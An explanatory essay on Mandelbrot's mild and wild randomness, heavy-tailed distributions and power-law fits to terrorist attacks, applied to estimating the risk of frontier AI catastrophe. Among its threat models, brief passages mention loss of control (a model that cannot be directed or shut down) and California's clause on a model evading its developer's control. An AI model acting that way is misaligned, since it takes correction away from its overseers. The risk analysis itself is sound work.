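# Mild and wild risk in estimates of AI catastrophe: what historical data can and cannot tell us

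## The two kinds of risk and the estimates made for frontier AI

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot distinguished mild randomness from wild randomness, chiefly in his work on market prices. When randomness is mild, no single observation matters much to the total and averages settle quickly, but when it is wild, one observation can outweigh all the others combined. The distinction now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because legislators, insurers and AI companies want estimates of the harm such models might do. The usual method multiplies how often a harm happens by how bad it is on average. This works when the randomness is mild, but it can go badly wrong when the randomness is wild, because the average may depend on an event that nobody has yet seen.

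Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb's *A focus on the exceptions that prove the rule*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2006, illustrates the difference between mild and wild risk with 1,000 people picked at random and put in a stadium. If the heaviest person anyone can think of joins them, that person makes up perhaps 0.5% of the total weight, even at 300 kg, more than three times the average. If Bill Gates joins them instead, with a fortune of about $80 billion, he holds some 99.9% of the wealth in the stadium. Mandelbrot and Taleb estimated that a person would have to weigh 30 million kg to make up a similar share of the total weight.

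Casinos and car insurers depend on mild randomness. Each spin of a roulette wheel is random, but the winning numbers average out over time. Scientific American's *Benoit Mandelbrot and the wildness of financial markets* describes a lecture at Columbia University in which Mandelbrot used this example. Similarly, no single road accident has much effect on a car insurer's income for the year. Both businesses rely on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent draws approaches the true mean, if that mean is finite.

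The two kinds also differ in how fast the odds fall as events get bigger. On a bell curve, the chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the average is 1 in 44. For four it is 1 in 32,000, and for eight it is 1 in 1.6 million billion, so each doubling costs far more than the one before. Mandelbrot and Taleb's figures for European wealth follow another pattern: 1 person in 250 has more than 2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than 4 million, 1 in 4,000 more than 8 million. Every doubling divides the number of people by four, however far up one goes. A tail of this shape is a power law, and the number that sets its rate of decline, here two, is the tail exponent. (In Mandelbrot's strict usage "wild" means infinite variance. With Taleb he used the word more loosely, for any quantity in which one observation can dominate the total.)

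The article classes height, weight and deaths from heart attacks as mild, and market returns, earthquakes, war deaths, casualties in terrorist attacks and "almost all man-made variables" as wild. It generalises to that last category from examples, without a statistical test, so it does not settle whether harm from AI is mild or wild. Some AI harms are much like car accidents. For example, bad advice from a chatbot does about as much harm to one customer as to the next, but other AI harms might be more like wars.

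### What an estimate contains

An estimate of catastrophic risk starts from a list of threat models, which are described routes by which an AI system could lead to serious harm. Four recur in the literature. In misuse for biological attack, a model gives people who lack the skill enough help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. In misuse for cyberattack, a model lets an attacker find and exploit software flaws faster, or against more targets, than the attacker could alone. In failure of critical systems, an AI system that runs part of a power grid or a payment network makes an error that spreads, without anyone intending harm. Loss of control, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it, stems from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the 2026 survey of experts and practised forecasters behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting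 Major Risks from AI*, respondents most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

For each threat model, the analyst then needs to know how often the harmful event happens (its frequency) and how large it is when it does (its severity). Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per year with each outcome weighted by its probability. Risk managers in many industries rank their problems this way, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international standard ISO 31000 advises it.

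Analysts of AI usually break the frequency down further, because nobody has a direct count of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often something sets off a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm that results. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses four factors for cyberattacks: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when one does.

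The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten criminal groups each use an AI model to attempt five large thefts a year, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10 million. That makes fifty attempts and one success a year. Suppose also that a faulty AI controller blacks out a region once every ten years, at a cost of $1 billion, and that an AI-assisted epidemic costing $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year.

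| Invented threat model | Frequency per year | Severity | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Regional blackout | 0.1 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Epidemic | 0.001 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The epidemic supplies 90% of the $1.11 billion total, and its probability is the hardest to estimate from experience. If that probability were 1 in 10,000 per year, the total would drop to $210 million, and if it were 1 in 100, the total would rise to about $10 billion. Twenty years without an epidemic would hardly help anyone choose between these estimates, since the chance of that happening is 99.8% at the lowest probability, 98% at the original estimate and 82% at the highest. Over the same twenty years there would be about twenty thefts, enough to reveal a bad estimate of their frequency.

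The table also makes the method look better than it is by giving each severity as a single number. A real blackout might cost $50 million or $50 billion, and if that spread is wild, the average may be very hard to estimate, or in the extreme case infinite. Murray and colleagues handle the spread by asking experts for a range for each factor and running simulations over the ranges. They can then estimate, for example, the probability that a year's cyber damage will exceed a stated sum. Two risks with the same expected loss can differ greatly on that measure. In the invented example, a hundred successful thefts a year would cost as much on average as the epidemic, but governments would not treat the two alike.

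When a harm has no precedent, there is no frequency to measure, so a single probability takes its place. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines the fear that experiments at a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Expected deaths are then the probability of destruction times the human population, about 6 billion at the time. One published safety bound allowed a probability of 2 in 100 million over ten years, which gives as many as 120 expected deaths. To bring the expectation well below one death, the probability would have to be far smaller than 1.6 in 10 billion. Nobody can establish a probability that small by running the experiment and counting. Physicists could at least appeal to the Moon, which has survived similar natural collisions for billions of years, but there is no comparable evidence for AI.

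Adding up the rows of such a table assumes that they do not overlap and that none is missing. Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, concede that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings. Missing rows are the worse problem, because the sum leaves out any threat model that nobody thought of, however much harm it might do. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a reactor or an aircraft might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this condition does not hold for frontier AI, whose models have general-purpose abilities and operate in open-ended settings.

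### Where catastrophe begins

The word "catastrophe" has no single threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

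This definition can exclude harms that meet its numerical thresholds. An honest error in power grid software appears to fall outside it, however many people die, unless the model had slipped out of control. Yet errors in critical infrastructure are one of the two routes that the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents named most often. The words "single incident" also exclude harms that build up slowly, such as job losses across an economy.

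An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois have since adopted virtually the same definition, with the lower figure, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the same two figures in a draft federal bill. The draft would let the government block the release of a model that imminently threatened harm on this scale.

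Other sources set different thresholds for catastrophe. OpenAI uses figures close to California's in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, and a much higher threshold in its internal *Preparedness Framework*. Insurers use a lower threshold than California's, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the highest of these, harm to about a tenth of humanity.

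| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' "catastrophic risk", in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | no figure | roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53, from AGORA | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| "Major harm event", Forecasting Research Institute | at least 50 killed | $100 billion |
| "Severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
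| "Catastrophic" harm, Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million killed | more than $100 billion |
| "Global catastrophe", Forecasting Research Institute | more than 10% of humanity killed within five years | no figure |
| "Catastrophic" risk, Grey and Segerie | about 10% of humanity affected | no figure |

A threshold of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, is about 16 million times a threshold of 50. Even similar rows differ. SB 53 and the "major harm event" both use the number 50, but their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of 100. Grey and Segerie count people affected, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths, so mass unemployment could qualify under Grey and Segerie's definition even if nobody died. They also distinguish catastrophe, from which humanity can recover, from existential catastrophe, from which it cannot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026)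 separates the two further by arguing that people could lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without any catastrophe beforehand. It also argues that a probability is meaningless unless someone specifies the event, the setting in which the AI operates and the time span.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050. The median estimate for a global catastrophe caused by AI by that year was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses fast.

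The choice of threshold also changes what history can contribute. Wars, epidemics, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents have often killed more than fifty people, so the legal threshold is well within the range of recorded disasters, but a threshold of a tenth of humanity is not. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population.

Mandelbrot and Taleb describe a way to estimate how often events larger than any on record will occur. If a market falls by 5% once every two years and the tail exponent is two, a fall of 10% should come every eight years and one of 15% every eighteen. (They print sixteen, apparently a slip.) Estimates of catastrophe require this kind of extrapolation, but the method assumes that whatever produced the small events also produces the large ones, with the same exponent however large the event.

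For AI that assumption is hard to check, and harder for some threat models than for others. There are many records of past cyberattacks, and the companion study by Murray's group uses threat intelligence and past cases to set a baseline for attacks without AI. The effect of AI on that baseline still has to be estimated by expert judgement. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues rely mainly on the lack of attacks in recent years, which sets an upper bound on the risk but gives little information about how bad a successful attack would be. Data on harm that AI has already caused are generally scarce. Beyond the known threat models are harms that *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes as "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts". For each kind of harm, the question is therefore whether past data are informative about its largest events, or only about the small ones that make up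 most of the records.

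## What heavy tails do to averages

Mandelbrot's case for wild randomness began with cotton prices. Unlike AI harm so far, cotton had a long record of the same quantity, so he could check whether an average settled as he added more days. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), he averaged the squares of the daily changes in the logarithm of the price, from each of two starting dates in 1900. This average, the sample second moment, measures how widely prices vary, and it nearly equals the variance because the changes average close to zero. If the changes followed a bell curve, the average would typically be within 5% of its final value after 1,000 trading days. For cotton, it kept jumping and did not seem to approach any limit.

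The standard model, which Louis Bachelier had proposed in 1900, treated successive price changes as independent draws from a bell curve. Economists had known since at least 1915 that real prices make large moves more often than this model predicts. Some attributed the largest changes to particular causes and excluded them. Mandelbrot objected that there need not be a gap between these "outliers" and the other changes, so any cutoff is arbitrary. Others assumed that a few changes came from a second, very broad bell curve, but Mandelbrot thought that matching the data would take more and more such curves.

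Mandelbrot's own explanation was that the average of the squared changes had no fixed value to settle to, because the underlying variance was infinite. Variance can be infinite even though every price change is finite, if large changes become rare slowly enough. Take a power law with a tail exponent α of 1.7, about the value Mandelbrot used for cotton, and sort the changes into bands, each covering sizes twice as large as the band below. From one band to the next, the changes become about 3.25 times rarer (2 to the power 1.7), but their squares become four times larger. Each band adds about 23% more to the average square than the one below it, so the total grows without limit as longer records reach higher bands. The average size of a change is still finite, because sizes only double from band to band while the changes become 3.25 times rarer.

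The curves Mandelbrot fitted are stable distributions, a family that the mathematician Paul Lévy described in 1925. Adding two independent draws from a stable distribution gives a distribution of the same shape, only broader. The bell curve is the member with α equal to two, and the only one with finite variance. The others have power-law tails with α below two, and their spread grows faster as draws accumulate. Over 100 days, a price whose daily changes follow a bell curve spreads ten times as far as in one day, while a price with α = 1.7 spreads about 15 times as far.

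Mandelbrot's model predicted that daily and monthly changes in the logarithm of price would follow the same curve at different scales, because a month's change is the sum of its daily changes. To test this, he plotted daily changes from 1900–1905 and 1944–58 and monthly changes from 1880–1940 on doubly logarithmic axes. The plots roughly matched when he shifted them horizontally. The size of the shift implied that a month contained about 18 independent days, somewhat fewer than the number of trading days. Successive daily changes were therefore probably not quite independent, although his model assumed they were.

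When price changes follow a bell curve, a large monthly change comes from many days that each contribute a little. When α is below two, a few days supply nearly all of a very large monthly change, and the largest day's share does not shrink toward zero as the number of days grows. In the 1962 abstract of *The variation of certain speculative prices*, Mandelbrot wrote that the largest of many terms "provides an appreciable proportion of their sum". This sum is of deviations from the mean, a distinction that hardly matters for cotton prices but does matter for harms, which never cancel out.

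Mandelbrot found that large movements in cotton prices were a simple extrapolation of ordinary ones, so a single curve covered both ordinary days and crashes. He wrote that he had "not the slightest idea why" this should be so.

### Mild, slow and wild

Mandelbrot later turned the contrast between cotton prices and the bell curve into a general classification of randomness in his 1997 book *Fractals and Scaling in Finance*. In a 1998 interview for the video archive Web of Stories, he compared states of randomness to solids, liquids and gases, which all obey the same laws of mechanics but have to be studied with different tools.

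The states of randomness differ in concentration, or how much of a total can come from a single draw. In *Distribution of price change*, another part of the interview, Mandelbrot compares small groups of two to four draws with large groups of thousands. Under mild randomness, no single draw makes up much of the total in either size of group, while under wild randomness one draw can do so in both. Slow randomness lies between them, since a single draw often dominates a small group but not a sufficiently large one.

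The book divides these three into seven, mostly by their moments. The moment of order q is the average of the qth power of a quantity, so the first moment is the mean and the second determines the variance. The qth root of the qth moment is a typical size that gives more weight to extreme values as q rises, and how fast it grows with q separates the two slow states.

| State | What defines it | Example |
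|---|---|---|
| Proper mild | a large sum of two draws splits about evenly | bell curve |
| Borderline mild | two draws may split unevenly, but large groups even out | exponential distribution |
| Slow, with moments that grow moderately | all moments finite; the qth root grows no faster than some power of q | stretched exponential, in which the chance of exceeding x is e to the power −√x |
| Slow, with moments that grow very fast | all moments finite; the qth root grows faster than any power of q | lognormal distribution |
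| Pre-wild | variance finite, some higher moments infinite | power law with α = 2.5 |
| Wild | variance infinite, some lower moment finite | power law with α = 1.5 |
| Extreme | every moment infinite | log-Cauchy distribution, whose logarithm is a stable variable with α = 1 |

The "wild" row includes both a power law with α = 1.5, whose mean is finite, and one with α = 0.8, whose mean is infinite. The label "wild" is therefore not enough to tell whether the expected loss is finite.

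A lognormal quantity, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has finite moments and satisfies the textbook theorems, but its average can take a very large sample to settle. Mandelbrot, in *A case against the lognormal distribution* (1997), calls it the prototype of slow randomness and likens a very skewed lognormal to glass, which physicists regard as an extremely viscous liquid. Suppose the median loss from some type of accident is $1 million, and each standard deviation on the logarithmic scale multiplies the loss by about 20. The mean loss is then $90 million, and half of that comes from losses above $8 billion, which occur once in 740 accidents. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% takes about 800,000 accidents, compared with 100 if losses are exponential.

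An analyst with a few hundred cases would therefore take little comfort from finding that severity is lognormal rather than power-law. That finding might also be hard to establish. In 1998 Mandelbrot said that skilled statisticians had disagreed for years over whether incomes and similar quantities are lognormal or follow a power law. He concluded that their tests were probably unsuited to the question.

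### Which theorem fails

Averages can still be meaningful when the variance is infinite. For independent draws from one distribution, the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean, while the central limit theorem also needs a finite variance. The common claim that averages are meaningless when the variance is infinite confuses the two theorems.

The doubling argument used for cotton shows when a power law has a finite mean and a finite variance. Going up one band multiplies the contribution to the mean by 2 to the power 1−α, so the contributions shrink only when α is above one. It multiplies the contribution to the average square by 2 to the power 2−α, so those contributions shrink only when α is above two. When α is between one and two, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean slowly.

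| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Error of the average shrinks in proportion to | Data needed for a tenfold gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | finite | finite | n to the power −1/2 | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | n to the power −1/3 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.14 | finite | infinite | n to the power −0.12 | about 140 million times as much |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite | does not shrink | no amount is enough |

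The general rule between one and two is that the error shrinks as n to the power −(1−1/α). It comes from the largest draw. If the smallest possible value is 1, the largest of n draws is typically about n to the power 1/α, because that is the size which one draw in n exceeds. At α = 1.5 the largest of 1,000 draws is around 100, and it alone adds 0.1 to the average. The largest of a million draws is around 10,000 and adds 0.01. Whether a draw of that size turns up, and exactly how big it is, is the main source of error, so it takes 1,000 times the data to make the error ten times smaller. (An exponent of 1.14 may look like a curiosity, but at that value the largest fifth of events supplies about 82% of the total, close to the familiar 80/20 rule.)

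The errors also have a different shape. When the variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that their distribution approaches a bell curve, and the usual error bars, the sample's standard deviation divided by the square root of n, are about right in large samples. With α between one and two, the errors instead approach one of Lévy's stable distributions. Mandelbrot's 1963 paper quotes the theorem behind this: if sums of independent draws, suitably rescaled, approach any fixed shape, that shape is a stable distribution. (At exactly two, the variance is infinite but the sums still approach a bell curve, after a slightly different rescaling.) The usual error bars can still be computed, since every sample has a finite standard deviation, but they no longer have their usual meaning.

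For losses, the sample average usually falls below the true mean. Most samples contain too few of the very large events, and the occasional sample contains one that pushes the average far above the true mean. As samples grow, the chance that the average is too low approaches 1/α, which is about 67% at α = 1.5 and 88% at α = 1.14. Mandelbrot noticed something similar in 1963 about estimates of a price trend. The most likely value was biased, mainly because it understated changes "so large as to be catastrophic", and he suggested that a forecaster might want to treat those changes separately.

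His result about the largest term still allows that term's share of the total to shrink as losses accumulate. If losses are positive and have a finite mean, the total grows in proportion to n, while the largest loss grows only as n to the power 1/α. At α = 1.5, the largest of 1,000 losses makes up about 3% of the total, and the largest of a million about 0.3%. If α is below one, the share does not shrink as n grows. At α = 0.8, the total averages about five times the largest loss, whether there have been a thousand losses or a billion.

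When α is one or less, the average tends to keep growing as more data come in. At α = 0.8, sixteen times as much data typically doubles the average. At α = 1 the average grows more slowly, and each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 times the minimum loss to it.

All of these rates assume independent draws from a stationary process. If losses cluster or the process changes over time, a record of n losses provides less information than n such draws would.

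### Whether the variance of prices is infinite

Other economists soon tested Mandelbrot's claim, and it has not held for prices in general. In *Scaling in financial prices*, Mandelbrot (2001) acknowledges that Eugene Fama found power-law tails with α above two in the 1960s, and that R. R. Officer found in 1972 that the distribution of price changes has different shapes at different time scales, whereas a stable distribution would keep the same shape. In the 1990s, physicists with much larger sets of stock prices mostly found exponents near three, which imply a finite variance.

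In a 1973 *Econometrica* paper, the economist Peter Clark offered another possible explanation for the heavy tails in cotton prices. He argued that markets are more active on some days than on others. If price changes follow a bell curve for any given level of activity, and activity varies from day to day, the mixture has heavy tails but finite variance. Clark used trading volume to measure activity in cotton futures, and the mixture fitted the price changes better than a stable distribution did.

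In a hypothetical market, the daily price change has a standard deviation of 1% on nine days in ten and 4% on the rest. A move of more than 8% in either direction then happens about one day in 220. Such a move would happen about one day in 2.4 million if price changes followed a single bell curve with the same overall variance.

Mandelbrot did not dispute the new exponents. In the 2001 paper he argued that α must be below two only if price changes are independent and their distribution keeps the same shape at every time scale. His later model dropped independence, letting calm and turbulent periods persist at all scales, and could produce any exponent above one.

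In *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, the physicist Bouchaud (2026) writes that the tails of market returns are fat but not stable in Lévy's sense, and that very large returns are rarer than a stable distribution predicts. The variance is therefore not infinite in Mandelbrot's original sense. Bouchaud still thinks Mandelbrot was right in 1963 on the main point, that extreme moves are far more common than a bell curve allows, and that markets generate many of them without any identifiable news.

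The cotton chart could have misled because, over a few years, a second moment that climbs very slowly looks much like one that settles very slowly. If α is 1.7, the second moment grows as the record lengthens, but ten times as much data typically raises it by only about 50%. If α is 3, the second moment settles, but the squared changes have a tail exponent of 1.5, so its error shrinks only as n to the power −1/3. Persistent turbulence slows the settling further. An erratic second moment is therefore good evidence against the bell curve but rather weak evidence of infinite variance.

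Mandelbrot's favourite illustrations of concentration need some care too. He reported that ten days in the 1980s accounted for 40% of the decade's return on the Standard & Poor's 500 index of US shares, and Mandelbrot and Taleb put the share from ten days in fifty years at 63%. Gains and losses largely cancel in a return, unlike deaths in a count, so a few fairly large days can make up much of the small sum that remains, even if the tails are mild.

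Some economic quantities do have tails heavy enough to interfere with averaging. Bouchaud cites the sizes of companies, which roughly follow a power law with α near one, and the economist Xavier Gabaix's argument that shocks to the largest companies therefore do not average out across an economy. If a million companies of equal size fluctuated independently, their combined output would vary 0.1% as much, in percentage terms, as that of a single company. If their sizes instead followed a power law with α equal to one, it would vary about 9% as much. The shocks in this example can be mild, because the heavy tail is in the sizes of the companies.

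### Counting observations with kappa

The limit theorems describe what happens as the sample size grows toward infinity, but an analyst with 30 or 300 incidents wants to know how much an average improves at that sample size. Taleb (2020) measures this in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* with a quantity he calls kappa (κ).

It starts from the total of n draws and its mean deviation, the average distance, ignoring sign, between the total and its expected value. Call the mean deviation M(n). For a bell curve M(n) grows as the square root of n. Kappa compares the actual growth with that benchmark:

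κ = 2 − ln(n) / ln(M(n)/M(1))

Taleb's kappa, which measures how slowly an average settles as data accumulate, is zero for a bell curve. For a stable distribution with α between one and two it equals 2−α, so it approaches one as α falls toward one, where the mean ceases to exist. Unlike the tail exponent, kappa can also be calculated for a lognormal distribution, and for any number of draws.

Taleb's example is Student's t distribution with α = 3, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails that resembles the returns on many shares. Adding a second draw multiplies the mean deviation of the total by exactly 1.5, compared with 1.41 for a normal distribution. Putting 1.5 into the definition gives a κ of 0.29.

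How many of these draws does it take for an average to be as steady as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve? Taleb's published formula raises 30 to the power 1/(1−κ), which gives 120. That exponent does not follow from his definition. If M(n) grows as n to the power 1/(2−κ), then the average, which is the total divided by n, has a mean deviation that shrinks as n to the power −(1−κ)/(2−κ). Setting this equal to the bell curve's 30 to the power −1/2 gives

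n = 30 to the power (2−κ) / (2(1−κ))

which is about 60. Even 60 is somewhat too many, because κ falls as draws accumulate. Measured over the first 30 draws it is 0.19, and the answer drops to about 45, which a direct calculation of the mean deviation confirms.

At α = 3, heavy tails mean an analyst needs about 50% more observations, which is inconvenient but manageable. Once the variance is infinite, the number needed rises steeply, and so does the effect of the error in the published formula. For a stable distribution with α = 1.14, κ is 0.86. Matching 30 draws from a bell curve then takes about a million observations by the definition of κ, but 35 billion by the published formula. Nobody has data on even a million comparable catastrophes, so Taleb's practical warning holds in that range, but his sample sizes need correcting.

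### A worked loss, with and without a cap

Small changes in α affect how often large events occur. In Mandelbrot and Taleb's market example, a 15% fall would occur every 18 years at α = 2, every 54 years at α = 3, and about every ten years at α = 1.5. Small changes in α can affect the average loss far more.

Suppose a type of AI failure costs at least $1 million each time, and its losses follow a Pareto distribution, meaning a power law all the way up from the minimum. When α is above one, the mean loss is the minimum multiplied by α/(α−1), which is $3 million at α = 1.5 and $11 million at α = 1.1. At α = 1, the mean is infinite.

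The expected loss cannot be infinite, if only because the amount that can be lost is finite. A natural fix is to rule out losses above some cap. The table uses a cap of $100 trillion, very roughly one year of world economic output.

| α | Mean loss, no cap | Mean loss, capped at $100 trillion | Share of the capped mean from losses above $1 trillion | How often a loss exceeds $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
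| 1.5 | $3 million | $3 million | 0.09% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $9.3 million | 11% | 1 in 4 million |
| 1 | infinite | $18 million | 25% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.8 | infinite | $155 million | 62% | 1 in 63,000 |

Every mean and variance in the capped column is finite, so both theorems apply again, but this helps less in practice than one might hope. At α = 1, a quarter of the mean comes from losses that happen once in a million incidents. At α = 0.8, the mean also depends heavily on the cap. Raising the cap tenfold increases the mean from $155 million to $248 million, while the same change adds only $2.3 million at α = 1. The means also depend on how the cap is applied. If losses above $100 trillion count as exactly $100 trillion instead of being impossible, the means become $19 million at α = 1 and $195 million at α = 0.8.

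The cap is easier to choose for deaths, because it is the number of people alive. Taleb's book has a chapter on such phenomena, whose means only appear to be infinite.

The example assumes α is known. An analyst estimating it from past incidents could easily be unsure whether it was 0.8 or 1.1, and the capped means for those two values differ by a factor of about 17. At α = 1.5, the cap makes almost no difference, and a few thousand incidents would give a usable average.

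At α = 1 with the cap in place, 1,000 recorded incidents would contain, on average, one loss above $1 billion. Losses below $1 billion have a mean of about $7 million, so an estimate of the expected loss from a record without a larger one would be well under half the true value. Losses above $1 trillion supply a quarter of the mean, but the record would almost certainly contain none, because they occur only about once in a million incidents.

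## Wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics

The worked example above assumed a value for the tail exponent α. In practice, analysts have to estimate α from past events, and those closest in scale to an AI catastrophe are wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics. Statisticians have fitted power laws to all three but still disagree about how far to extrapolate from them.

### Testing for a power law

Many studies follow a procedure that Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009. It first chooses a threshold, because real data rarely follow a power law across their whole range. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary events that may have little in common with extreme ones, and if it is too high, few events are left to fit. The procedure tries each possible threshold, fits a power law to the events above it, and measures the widest gap between the fitted curve and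 the data. It keeps the threshold for which this gap is smallest.

The fitting uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the recorded events most probable. If n events lie above the threshold u, and their sizes are x₁ to xₙ, the answer is

α = n / (ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u))

An event at the threshold adds nothing to the sum of logarithms used to estimate α, and one a thousand times larger adds only 6.9. A single giant event therefore changes the estimate of α far less than it changes the average loss. The standard error of the estimate is about α divided by the square root of n, the number of events at or above the threshold.

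The best-fitting power law may still describe the data badly. To check, the analyst draws many artificial samples from it, fits a power law to each in the same way, and counts how many deviate more from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. If very few do, the power law is implausible. Even if many do, other curves might also be plausible, so the analyst then uses a likelihood-ratio test. This test compares how probable the data are under the power law and under a rival, usually a lognormal, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

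Even when the power law is right, the estimate of α can be too imprecise to use. If 50 events lie above the threshold and the estimate is 1.2, the standard error is 0.17 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.87 to 1.53, so the mean could be finite or infinite. Among events above the threshold, the share at least 10,000 times as large as the threshold is 1 in 2,900 at α = 0.87, 1 in 63,000 at 1.2 and 1 in 1.4 million at 1.53. The highest and lowest of these frequencies differ by a factor of more than 400, even before counting any error in the threshold or the choice of curve.

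### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Their fitting procedure set the threshold at ten deaths, which left 994 attacks, and estimated a density exponent of 2.4, equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.4. A power law with this exponent has a finite mean and infinite variance. The power law comfortably passed the plausibility test, but lognormal and stretched exponential distributions fitted about as well.

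To estimate how likely an attack as deadly as 9/11 had been, they removed 9/11 from the data. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq, with about 500 deaths. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, refitted the tail each time, and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, the toll in New York. Under the power law, about 1 deadly attack in 37,000 is that large, which gives a 30% chance over 13,274 attacks. Under the lognormal, it is 1 in 111,000, which gives an 11% chance. When they let the tail's threshold vary from sample to sample, the power-law figure rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. They considered even 11% too high to call 9/11 an outlier.

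Forecasting the next decade also required a guess at the number of attacks. Clauset and Woodard used three scenarios.

| Tail model | Chance in 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 deadly attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

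The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events" with six replies. Mohler (2013) pointed out that most of the spread in the forecasts, from 4% to 94%, came from uncertainty about the frequency of attacks rather than from the choice of curve. His model, in which the rate of attacks drifts but tends to return to an average, supported the middle scenario.

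Other replies challenged how the tail was modelled. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve of extreme value theory, which includes the power law but can also bend downwards or stop at a finite limit. The estimated chance of an attack as large as 9/11 was 9% with a threshold of ten deaths, 1% with a threshold of 50, and close to zero with a threshold of 100. They compared the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms supply most of the data but tropical storms supply the extremes, and questioned whether 853 attacks were really comparable to 9/11.

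A high threshold, however, leaves fewer events to estimate from, so the result depends more on each one. Reich and Porter left out 9/11, by far the most informative event above 100 deaths, and had only 33 attacks left in that range. At a threshold of ten deaths, leaving out 9/11 raises the estimated exponent by only about 0.01.

Mohler thought the method for choosing the threshold was at fault. Far out in the tail, the fitted and observed cumulative curves are both close to 100%, so the gap between them is tiny even if the curve fits badly there. When he fitted attacks with explosives using a power law that could change slope at 80 deaths, the estimated historical chance of a 9/11-sized explosives attack fell from 37% to about 4%. That estimate depends on 43 attacks, which Mohler acknowledged might be too few.

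The error bars were also too narrow in some conditions. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial data with a known chance of catastrophe. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law as the only curve with a published mechanism that might produce the pattern. They also argued that more flexible curves tend to overfit when the threshold is high and the data are few. They conceded that there is no clear statistical rule for comparing fits with different thresholds, because raising the threshold changes the sample.

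Later attacks count against the lightest tails but do not settle how heavy the tail is. No attack from 2012 to 2021 clearly matched 9/11, although the number of deadly attacks rose well above its 2007 level in the middle of the decade. In the scenario of 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of no such attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so the absence favours the lognormal by only about three to two. Smaller attacks are stronger evidence. In June 2014 the Islamic State killed between 1,000 and 1,700 captured cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq, and in October 2023 the Hamas-led attack on Israel killed about 1,200 people. Clauset and Woodard's power law implies two or three attacks above 1,000 deaths per decade at 2,000 deadly attacks a year. Reich and Porter's best fit above 100 deaths implies that only about 1 in 50,000 attacks in that range would kill 1,000.

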